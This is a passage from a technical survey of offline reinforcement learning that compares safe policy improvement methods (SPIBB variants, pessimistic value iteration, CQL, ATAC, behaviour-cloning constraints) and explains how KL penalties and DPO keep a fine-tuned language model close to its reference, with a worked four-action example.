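*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) gives a simple counterexample to the assumption. One state has a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n = 4 and the dataset contains 100 visits to the first state, so each end state has about 25. Error estimates shrink with the square root of the count, so they are about twice as large at the end states as at the first state. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows them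 to grow by a factor of only 1.05. In general the error grows by a factor of at least √n, so two end states are enough to violate the assumption at this discount factor.

The failure also occurs outside contrived cases. On the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues looked for a baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for all pairs. They found none for any discount factor above 0.6.

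Their repair adds a condition. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline:

Σₐ Q̂(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σₐ Q̂(s,a) π_b(a|s)

Q̂(s,a) is the average return the baseline earned after taking action a in state s, calculated directly from the recorded runs. If these returns are independent, the loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where ε is now Soft-SPIBB's budget and G_max is the largest absolute return. The added condition prevents the estimated effect of the change from being negative, and the budget limits the error in that estimate. The error estimate for this version contains log(2|S||A|/δ), without the 2^|S|, so it grows much more slowly with the number of states.

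The repaired method did slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB in tests with tuned settings. The flaw in the proof left Soft-SPIBB without a guarantee but had not made it perform badly.

Scholl and colleagues then checked whether the valid guarantees were useful. In their test problem, a boat on a 5×5 river earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The baseline scores 29.5 and the best policy 43.1. They chose settings that guaranteed a score of at least 21.5, 8 below the baseline. With 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs of the repaired method averaged 29.7, barely above the baseline. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 when the error estimate also used the variance of the returns. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests it is looser than necessary.

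They calculated that Πb-SPIBB would need a threshold of 1,832,114 samples per state-action pair for the same tolerated loss, though the theorem's formula gives about 2.07 million for their values. They left Πb-SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline unless the dataset had far more than 10 million steps.

DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes, had a much tighter guarantee. With a million steps, its guaranteed minimum was 37.6, and its worst 1% of runs averaged 38.0. But the guarantee relies on approximations, such as treating the action values as normally distributed.

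### Getting more from the same data

Wienhöft and colleagues remove the 2^|S| that raises the data requirement in SPIBB's theorem, without changing the algorithm. Their proof replaces an action that has many possible next states with a chain of yes-or-no steps, each of which determines whether the action led to one particular state. The chain leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The states it adds affect the bound only through the logarithm, which becomes log(8|S|²|A|²/δ). A further version replaces the general error bound with one based on the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a single yes-or-no probability.

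With the same values as before (4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05), the formulas give these thresholds in millions of samples per pair:

| States | Original theorem | Yes-or-no steps | With the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 18 | 13 |
| 100 | 101 | 22 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 28 | 22 |

The gain is large for big problems, but all of these thresholds are still impractical, as Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, they ran SPIBB with an ordinary threshold, computed the resulting ζ, which was loose, and used the new bounds to find a smaller threshold with the same ζ. With the smaller threshold, the learner in the gridworld began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. This shows that a lower threshold can work well, although the guarantee that both thresholds share is too weak to be useful.

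*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends SPIBB to problems where the learner sees only part of the state. It treats a limited history of observations as the state, which is valid if older observations add no information, and uses the structure of these histories to tighten the bound.

Pooling counts is another way to reach a threshold sooner. On a slippery floor, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere, so a slip on one tile is evidence about all the others. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) lets the designer declare which state-action pairs follow the same probabilities, and SPIBB then adds up their counts. This reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the gridworld and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent.

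Pooling also spreads mistakes, since one wrong estimate affects many pairs. In three test problems, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect. The losses stayed within the theorem's limits, but those limits were very loose. In a simulated taxi task, the theorem allowed a loss of about 2,895.

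### Adding an absolute safety limit

All these guarantees compare the new policy with the baseline. If the baseline crashes in one run out of ten, a policy that does the same satisfies the criterion. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a separate limit on risk. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, which states are the goal, and which transitions are possible. The method uses the dataset to calculate a range for each transition probability, then finds the highest chance, within those ranges, that each action will lead to an unsafe state before the goal. A *shield* blocks any action for which this chance is above a limit, and also removes it from the baseline.

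In the experiments, the limit was 20% in three tasks and 1% in a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. The thresholds N∧ ranged from 3 to 7, which is too low for SPIBB's own theorem to give a useful guarantee. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

With high probability, each action that the shield allows is within the limit, but the policy as a whole may exceed it. The calculation assumes that the safest available choices follow the action, and it ignores risks already taken, so several permitted risks can add up. Where no action met the limit, the shield allowed those that came closest.

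### Testing the finished policy

A designer can also leave the training method unrestricted and test its result. In high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, the learner trains a candidate policy on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute a lower confidence limit on the candidate's value, for example by inverse probability weighting. If the limit is above the baseline's value, the candidate replaces the baseline; otherwise the baseline stays. Because the candidate is trained without the test data, a value estimate that was too high by chance in training can't help it pass.

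In the four-action example, such a test needs far less data than SPIBB's theorem. The policy that plays B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time is 0.18 better than the baseline. With δ = 0.05, it has about an even chance of passing the test with 640 fresh draws from the baseline. SPIBB's theorem can show that the same policy is no worse than the baseline only if the margin is at most the credit of about 0.18, which requires about 5,700 draws of B. Since the baseline plays B only 9% of the time, the dataset would need about 63,000 draws in total.

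The advantage disappears when a policy makes many decisions in a row. The weight of a recorded run is the product of its density ratios. If the new policy is 11 times as likely as the baseline to take each of ten successive actions, the weight is 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, and the estimate depends almost entirely on whether such a run is in the data. Laroche and colleagues cite a result showing that the data needed for this kind of test grows exponentially with the number of steps. In SPIBB's theorem, the margin grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) if V_max stays fixed. In their gridworld, high-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, but it was cautious on small datasets and stayed well short of the optimum on large ones.

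A designer could combine the approaches by training with SPIBB at a practical threshold and testing the result on held-out data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for single decisions between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The learner first finds the policy with the highest estimated value and other policies that score nearly as well. For each of these others, it builds a candidate policy that abstains on the patients for whom that policy and the top one disagree. It then uses a separate part of the data to choose the best candidate. In this comparison, abstaining earns the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus, so a larger bonus leads to more abstentions.

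Where the learned policy abstains, the learner uses the baseline's choice. It then tests the resulting policy against the baseline on held-out data. If the policy fails, the learner tries again with a larger bonus. Each test is stricter than a single test would be, to allow for the repeated attempts. Like SPIBB, the method falls back on the baseline for individual decisions, but it does so where good policies disagree instead of where counts are low.

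In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions with δ = 0.05, the method kept its rate of false approvals at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more samples, it improved on the baseline more often and by a larger margin than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement did. It also beat a simpler learner that never abstained but had to pass the same test, although the simpler learner did better with 500 samples or fewer.

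The method's theory assumes that both options have at least some fixed probability in the data for every kind of patient. An action like D violates that assumption.

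## How does pessimistic offline reinforcement learning treat rarely tried actions?

A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin of error from each action's estimated value, then picks the action with the highest result. The margin grows gradually as data becomes sparser, so unlike SPIBB, the learner uses no threshold to separate rare actions from common ones.

The marked-down estimate is called a *lower confidence bound*, or LCB. For a single state with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues compute it as

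LCB(a) = r̂(a) − √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here r̂(a) is the average recorded reward, |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one margin is too small. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. The margin is proportional to 1/√N(a). An action with no draws gets an estimate of 0 and a margin of 1.

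With four actions and δ = 0.1, the margin is 1.48/√N(a), and the running example looks like this:

| Action | Draws | Estimate | Margin | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| B | 9 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The learner always plays A, so its win rate is 0.600. It avoids C but does slightly worse than the baseline's 0.614, because the baseline's occasional plays of B raised its win rate. SPIBB would have kept those plays by copying them from the baseline.

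The learner's choice depends heavily on the width of the margin, c/√N(a). It picks C if c is below 0.33, B if c is between 0.33 and 0.78, and A if c is above 0.78. B wins at a rate of 0.80. Hoeffding's inequality gives c = 1.48 here, and even δ = 1, which means no confidence at all, gives c = 1.02, so no choice of δ leads the learner to B with this dataset. With more data, if the estimates matched the true win rates and the baseline kept generating draws in the same proportions, the learner would switch to B after about 285 draws in total, 26 of them of B.

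### What the margin buys

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within its margin of the true value. In that case, the chosen action's true value is at least its lower confidence bound (LCB). Because the learner picks the action with the highest LCB, that bound is at least as high as the LCB of any other action a, which is at most twice a's margin below a's true value. The learner therefore loses at most twice a's margin compared with always playing a.

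Only the comparison action's margin appears in this limit. A thousand other actions with one lucky draw each would widen every margin slightly, through the logarithm, but they would not mislead the learner as they do a greedy one. In the example, the learner loses at most 0.31 compared with always playing A and at most 0.99 compared with always playing B. For a policy that mixes actions, the limit is twice the average margin, or 0.40 for the baseline. The actual loss was 0.014, so the guarantee is as loose here as SPIBB's guarantees tend to be.

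Researchers usually express the data requirement through *concentrability*. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s,a) be that pair's share of the data distribution. Then

single-policy concentrability: C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

all-policy concentrability: C = max over π of C^π

In the example, C^π is the policy's largest density ratio, which is 1.1 for always playing A and 11 for always playing B. The all-policy number is infinite because of D.

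With several states, concentrability also depends on how often the data reach each state. Suppose playing B leads to a second state where the baseline again plays B 9% of the time. Only 0.81% of the baseline's runs contain both plays, so a policy that always plays B has a concentrability of about 123.

Standard analyses of offline learning without pessimism require the all-policy number to be finite, but it is infinite whenever the baseline avoids some action. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a pessimistic learner only needs the single-policy number to be finite for the policy it is compared with. In a single state, with a large enough dataset of n draws, its loss is at most 2√(C^π log(2|A|/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here n/C^π is the expected count of the action that π plays, so the bound again depends on how often that action is tried. Competing with always playing B to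 a given accuracy therefore takes ten times as much data as competing with always playing A.

This guarantee covers any policy that the data represent well, which always includes the behaviour policy because its concentrability is 1. It does not protect a trusted baseline that did not generate the data. Suppose a hospital has just made a new drug its standard treatment, and nearly all its records predate the change. SPIBB would keep prescribing the new drug at the guideline's rate, but a pessimistic learner would tend to return to the old drug because most of the evidence is about that drug.

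### Following the margin through many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the same idea to problems with a fixed number of steps, H. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards:

1. At the last step, estimate each action's reward in each state and subtract the margin.
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and use that result as the state's value.
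3. Go back one step. For each action, add the estimated reward to the estimated value of the next state, and subtract the margin for this step.
4. Clip the result so that it lies between zero and the largest return still possible, choose the best action, and repeat from step 3 until the first step.

Write Γ_h(s,a) for the margin at step h. If all the margins hold, the learner's loss compared with the optimal policy π* is at most

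2 · Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

The expectation is taken over the states and actions that π* would visit, so wide margins elsewhere don't loosen the bound. Jin and colleagues separate two sources of loss, "spurious correlation" and "intrinsic uncertainty". Spurious correlation is another name for the winner's curse, and subtracting the margin removes it from the bound. Intrinsic uncertainty remains because it comes from a shortage of data along the optimal policy's path, which no algorithm can make up for. The theorem assumes no minimum coverage, and it allows for the people who collected the data having changed their policy along the way.

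The penalties add up across steps. If an earlier step has 100 records, gives no reward and leads to the four-action state, then with γ = 0.9 the learner values it at 0.9 × 0.44 − 0.15 = 0.25, where 0.15 is the step's own penalty. Taking that step and then A would actually earn 0.54. A long chain of adequately sampled steps can therefore look worse than a short one.

When there are too many state-action pairs to count how often each appears in the data, Jin and colleagues describe each pair by a vector of features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. Their margin is a constant times the square root of the geometric novelty measure that Tuyls and colleagues later used for language models. They prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee in this setting, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

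Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a version for discounted problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its expected loss is at most √( |S| C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ n) ), where C* is the concentrability of the optimal policy. But the constants matter a great deal. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a million recorded steps, the margin used in the proof exceeds the largest possible return for every state-action pair. The algorithm then never updates its starting policy, which takes the most common recorded action in each state. As with SPIBB's N∧, users have to set the margin lower than the theorem supports to get a useful policy.

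Taking the most common action is a reasonable fallback when the data come mostly from an expert, but it can fail even with unlimited data. For any C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a one-step problem with several states in which this rule always loses at least C* − 1, because a bad action is the most common one in some of the states. Pessimism chooses the better action in those states once the data contain enough records of it. When C* is very close to 1, the error of the pessimistic method also shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so halving the error takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

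### Scoring the improvement instead of the policy

The learner in the example fell below the baseline because it compared the worst plausible value of each action and never asked how the baseline would do under the same conditions. *Relative pessimism* looks at the difference. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy that solves

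max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ]

where ξ ranges over every environment that the data leave plausible and ρ(π, ξ) is the value of π in that environment. The baseline scores exactly zero in all of them. The best score is therefore at least zero, and as long as the true environment is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline.

In the running example, A's true win rate plausibly lies between 0.44 and 0.76, and B's between 0.28 and 1. Moving probability from A to B could lower the overall win rate by as much as 0.47 per unit moved, and any other shift could lower it too. The learner therefore returns the baseline unchanged, with a win rate of 0.614. This caution also slows improvement. If the estimates matched the true rates, the learner would start moving probability from A to B only after about 1,050 draws, compared with 285 for the ordinary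 pessimistic learner.

Petrik and colleagues show why the two policies must be compared in the same environment. In their example, the baseline makes a mistake that loses it one point in a state the learner understands well. Both policies then pass through a poorly understood state that yields either +10 or −10. The new policy earns 11 or −9 and the baseline earns 10 or −10, so the new policy is one point ahead either way. A test that compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (+10) rejects the improvement.

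The solution may also have to randomize between actions. Suppose there are two plausible environments. One change gains one point in the first and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip gains half a point on average in both environments.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. The proposed approximation treats the outcomes of the baseline's own actions as known exactly, which is reasonable if the baseline generated plenty of data. On a small grid modelled on customers using a website, it clearly beat the more standard methods when samples were few, because it kept to the baseline where the model was poor.

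### From counts to neural networks

A neural network that estimates values has no count for each state and no simple margin. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead measures uncertainty by how much the value functions consistent with the data disagree. A value function is consistent if it has a small *Bellman error*, the difference between its value for each recorded step and the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For each policy, the method considers all the consistent value functions, called the *version space*, and takes the lowest value that any of them gives to the starting state. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

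Pessimism over a version space is less pessimistic than subtracting a margin at every step. Suppose an unknown quantity between −0.1 and 0.1 raises the reward of one step and lowers the reward of the next by the same amount. A step-by-step method subtracts 0.1 twice, although the total reward is certain. If every function in the version space respects this trade-off, the version-space method subtracts nothing.

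The data therefore count as covering a policy well if any value function that is badly wrong where the policy goes also has a noticeable error on the recorded steps. This can hold even when density ratios are huge, because a network may generalize correctly from one state to another. Xie and colleagues prove that their policy performs nearly as well as any covered policy, and that any shortfall relative to the behaviour policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They assume that the family of value functions can represent both the true values and any value function the learner computes from another. The exact method would have to evaluate every policy, so they also give a feasible version. Its error bound in the general case shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data.

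Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with relative pessimism. Their method, ATAC, trains two networks against each other. The critic looks for the value function f that minimizes

E[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ] + w · (squared Bellman error)

over the recorded pairs (s,a), where f(s,π) is the average value of the actions that the new policy would take. In other words, the critic searches for a plausible account of the data in which the new policy compares badly with the recorded actions. The policy network then tries to raise the first term. A policy identical to the behaviour policy scores zero on that term whatever the critic does, so with unlimited data the best policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for any weight w ≥ 0. At w = 0 the critic ignores rewards and the method reduces to imitation.

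With finite data some loss is possible, but it stays small as long as w is not too large. On data from a simulated one-legged robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for weights from 0.01 to 10, while a version with ordinary pessimism did so only within a narrow range. The wider range helps because w, like SPIBB's N∧, is hard to tune from old records alone.

The guarantee holds only if the policy network can reproduce the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the network could not do this on robot-hand tasks with data from human demonstrations, where no method in their comparison matched the recorded behaviour. On one task with a pen, the demonstrations scored 207.8 and the best learned policy scored 106.1.

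### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simpler method, CQL, that adds one term to the usual training objective:

α · ( E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ · (squared Bellman error)

Training pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the data. With one state the result has a simple form. If π̂_b(a) is the action's share of the dataset, then

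Q(a) = r̂(a) − α · ( π(a)/π̂_b(a) − 1 )

The markdown depends on the density ratio. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the markdown, averaged over the new policy's actions, equals α times the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, Σ (π − π̂_b)²/π̂_b. This divergence is 0.11 for a policy that always plays A, 10 for one that always plays B and 99 for one that always plays C.

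With α = 0.02, the policy with the highest marked-down value plays A 45% of the time, B 44.5% and C 10.5%. Its win rate is 0.647, better than the baseline's, but it plays C ten times as often as the baseline, based on one draw. Its estimated value, 0.67, is still too high.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of a policy is a true lower bound if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the required α shrinks as the data grow. Counts affect CQL only through this requirement. If the dataset were 100 times larger with the same proportions, C would have 100 draws instead of one and its Hoeffding margin would shrink to a tenth, but the CQL markdown would not change for a fixed α. The lower-bound result extends to linear models and to an idealized kind of neural network.

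A penalty on distance from the behaviour policy also hurts performance when that policy is poor. In tests on two simulated robots with mixtures of expert and random data, CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

Other methods restrict the policy directly. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) trains a model of the recorded actions and lets the learner choose only among actions that resemble what this model generates. TD3+BC adds a *behaviour cloning* term to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. The term penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. According to *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025), it affects only the policy's training and leaves the targets for the value estimates unconstrained. ReBRAC, a later method, can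 apply a penalty to both the policy's training and the value targets. It also uses deeper networks and larger training batches, according to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Closeness to recorded actions is a crude measure of evidence. If half the doctors in a dataset prescribed 10 mg of a drug and the other half 30 mg, the average squared distance to the recorded doses is smallest at 20 mg, which nobody tried. Cheng and colleagues add that constraints based on closeness don't depend on the rewards, so they hold the policy near bad recorded actions as firmly as near good ones.

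The methods differ in what they treat as uncertain and in how much of the theory survives in large problems:

| Method | Sign of poor coverage | Guarantee | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | Low count, or unusual features | Close to any covered policy | Needs a valid margin, which is hard to obtain |
| Version space (Xie and colleagues) | Consistent value functions disagree | Close to any covered policy | Holds under assumptions, but the exact method is infeasible |
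| ATAC | A consistent value function favours the recorded actions | No worse than the behaviour policy, up to sampling error | Holds under assumptions, if training finds near-optimal solutions |
| CQL | High density ratio | Estimated value is a lower bound | Extends to idealized networks |
| BCQ | Action unlike the recorded ones | Improvement guarantee for finite numbers of states | Lost, according to Cheng and colleagues |
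| TD3+BC | Distance from the recorded action | None comparable | None comparable |

### How the methods compare in recent tests

*In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists scores for simulated walking and running robots, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. Averaged over the eight tasks, plain behaviour cloning scores 54, TD3+BC 66, ReBRAC 76, CQL 78 and the newer DMG 90. CQL's lead over TD3+BC is largest on data saved while another learner was still training, which contain many poor actions. On two such datasets, CQL scores 77 and 95, compared with 42 and 59 for TD3+BC. This fits the objection that cloning keeps a policy close to the bad actions in the data as well as the good ones.

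Such rankings vary between papers and between tasks. For one of these datasets, from the one-legged robot, Cheng and colleagues listed CQL's score as 49 in 2022, not 95. For another dataset from the same robot, TD3+BC's score instead fell from 99.5 to 53.5. One likely cause, identified in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that researchers often copy scores from earlier papers, and CQL's original scores came from an older version of the datasets. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the learner sees only camera images, plain cloning generally beats CQL, and ReBRAC slightly beats cloning only after separate tuning for each dataset.

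A warehouse application shows how hard it is to choose between these methods without trying them out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) trained three methods five times each and compared them with the existing controller:

| Method | Change in estimated long-run value | Change in average immediate reward | Range of that change over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
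| CQL | +23% | −114% | −226% to +17% |
| BCQ | +10% | +1% | −2% to +4% |
| TD3+BC | +10% | −3% | −12% to +1% |

Fitted Q evaluation estimates long-run value by learning a value function from the same kind of records. A designer who trusted these estimates would choose CQL, although its immediate reward was worse than the existing controller's in four runs out of five, and BCQ's results barely changed from run to run. Immediate reward and long-run value can differ because a good policy may accept lower rewards early on. But estimates from a learned value function are most likely to be wrong for the policies that move furthest from the data.

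## How does a KL penalty hold a language model to its reference?

Conservative Q-learning marks an action down according to its density ratio, whatever its count. The KL penalty also works through the density ratio, but it uses the logarithm and measures distance from a reference policy, which may or may not have generated the data. The learner looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[ r̂(s,a) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

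Here, s is a prompt, a is a response, r̂ is the reward model's score, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β lets it move further away to get higher scores.

### From comparisons to a penalized score

Once developers have a fine-tuned model and a reward model, they use the fine-tuned model twice, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023): one copy stays fixed as the reference, and another becomes the policy and goes on learning. For each response it writes, the policy receives the modified reward

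R(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − β · log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times the KL divergence. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then makes responses with a high R more likely.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on this modified reward. Using only 5,000 human comparisons, they trained it to write continuations with positive sentiment, which people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. The researchers wanted the penalty to preserve some variety and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. The raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

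*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the KL penalty as a way to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. In both explanations, distance from the reference is a sign that the reward model's scores may be wrong.

### The best policy in closed form

For any one prompt, the policy that maximizes J has a simple formula:

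π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r̂(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) · exp( r̂(a)/β )

Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives

r̂(a) = β · log[ π*(a)/π_ref(a) ] + β · log Z

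Substituting this for r̂ in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy.

In the four-action example, the formula gives these results:

| β | A | B | C | KL divergence | Estimated win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
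| Baseline | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0.620 | 0.614 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.630 | 0.616 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.758 | 0.543 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 9% | 88% | 3.85 | 0.969 | 0.266 |

D's probability stays at zero for every β, because its reference probability is zero and β only changes the factor that multiplies it. At β = 0.5 the policy hardly moves from the reference. At β = 0.1 it triples B's share, which helps, but it also plays C 28% of the time because of one lucky draw. C's estimate is 0.40 higher than A's, so the odds of C against A grow by a factor of exp(0.40/0.1), or about 55, from 1:90 to 55:90.

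No choice of β does noticeably better than 0.616. The best β is about 0.4, and below about 0.23 the policy is worse than the baseline. SPIBB reached 0.794 from the same data with a threshold of 5, because it could change B's probability freely while keeping C's at 1%. Lowering β weakens the penalty on both at once, and C's probability rises faster because its estimate is higher.

### The Bayesian reading

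Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the closed form as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference is the prior, exp(r̂/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example at β = 0.1, the prior odds of C against A are 1:90, and the evidence multiplies them by 55.

On this reading, the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward model, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. A chat service that always gave the same answer to a request for gift ideas would be of little use, however good the answer. A posterior keeps the spread of the prior and shifts it towards better responses.

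But the "evidence" here is the score itself, and its strength doesn't depend on how many judgements went into it. An ordinary Bayesian estimate of C's chance of winning does depend on that number. If it starts with every chance equally likely, one win in one judgement gives an average estimate of 0.67, and 100 wins in 100 judgements give 0.99. The KL formula makes the same update for both records because both have a raw win rate of 1.00.

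Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways training can fail. Developers may define a bad target, or the algorithm may not reach it. The result at β = 0.05 is a failure of the first kind, because a better algorithm would only bring the learner closer to playing C 88% of the time. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

### Direct Preference Optimization

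Rafailov and colleagues use the closed form to skip the separate reward model. The rearranged formula expresses a response's score through the probabilities that the best policy and the reference assign to it, plus β · log Z. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response. But the usual model of human preference depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. If a₊ is the response that people preferred and a₋ is the one they rejected,

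P(a₊ preferred) = σ( β · log[ π(a₊|s)/π_ref(a₊|s) ] − β · log[ π(a₋|s)/π_ref(a₋|s) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. The model doesn't have to generate any new responses during training.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, a model trained without this weighting produced degenerate text. The full method matched or beat PPO-based training in summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

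β has the same role as before. To express a one-point lead in score (a 73% chance of preference), the policy must multiply the reference's odds of a₊ against a₋ by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns a mild human preference into a very large change in probabilities.

### A reference probability is not a count

The closed form contains no counts, but it can still track them if the reference generated the data. In n draws, an action with reference probability p then has an expected count of np. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) assume that the data came from the reference in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. When states and actions are few enough to list, their measure of how poorly the data cover a state-action pair is one divided by the product of the state's frequency and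 the action's reference probability. The pair's frequency in the data estimates the same product, so actions that the reference rarely takes are also the ones with little evidence.

Even so, the two quantities behave differently as the dataset grows. Like CQL's reduction in estimated value, the KL penalty doesn't change with extra data. The penalty for always playing C is 4.6β whether C has one draw or 100. Zhao and colleagues subtract a separate margin from the estimated reward, which shrinks as n grows.

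With a dataset so large that the estimates for A, B and C equal their true chances of winning, the same three values of β give very different results:

| β | True win rate with 100 draws | True win rate with exact estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| 0.1 | 0.543 | 0.685 |
| 0.05 | 0.266 | 0.769 |

Once data are plentiful, the setting that was safest with 100 draws misses most of the possible gain, since always playing B would earn 0.80. The setting that did very badly with 100 draws is now the best of the three. A designer who wants the learner to use the extra data has to lower β by hand.

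Experiments reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) fit this calculation. They normally used β = 0.05, but training with larger reward models, of 70 billion parameters, worked better with a lower value, so β was set to 0.0325 there. Lowering β did not help with smaller reward models. A larger reward model isn't the same as more data, but both probably make the scores more trustworthy.

The KL penalty has no link to the counts when the reference did not generate the data. Suppose a designer replaces the reference in the example with a model that plays C half the time, and collects no new draws. The penalty for always playing C falls from 4.6β to 0.7β, although the evidence for C is still one draw. Conversely, if people tested C ten thousand times in a separate study, the penalty under the original reference would still be 4.6β.

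Both mismatches can arise in practice. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes kept collecting judgements of the policy's newest responses and retraining the reward model on them. On one summarization dataset, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained only on judgements of the original model's text. The new judgements covered more of what the policy was writing, but the penalty still measured distance from the original model.

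DPO users often have a public set of comparisons but can't obtain the model that generated the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the source model. This reference only approximates the source, since it has never trained on the rejected responses.

### Adding up the penalty token by token

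A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of its density ratio is a sum with one term per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describe the common arrangement, in which the last token receives the reward model's score and every token receives its own share of the penalty.

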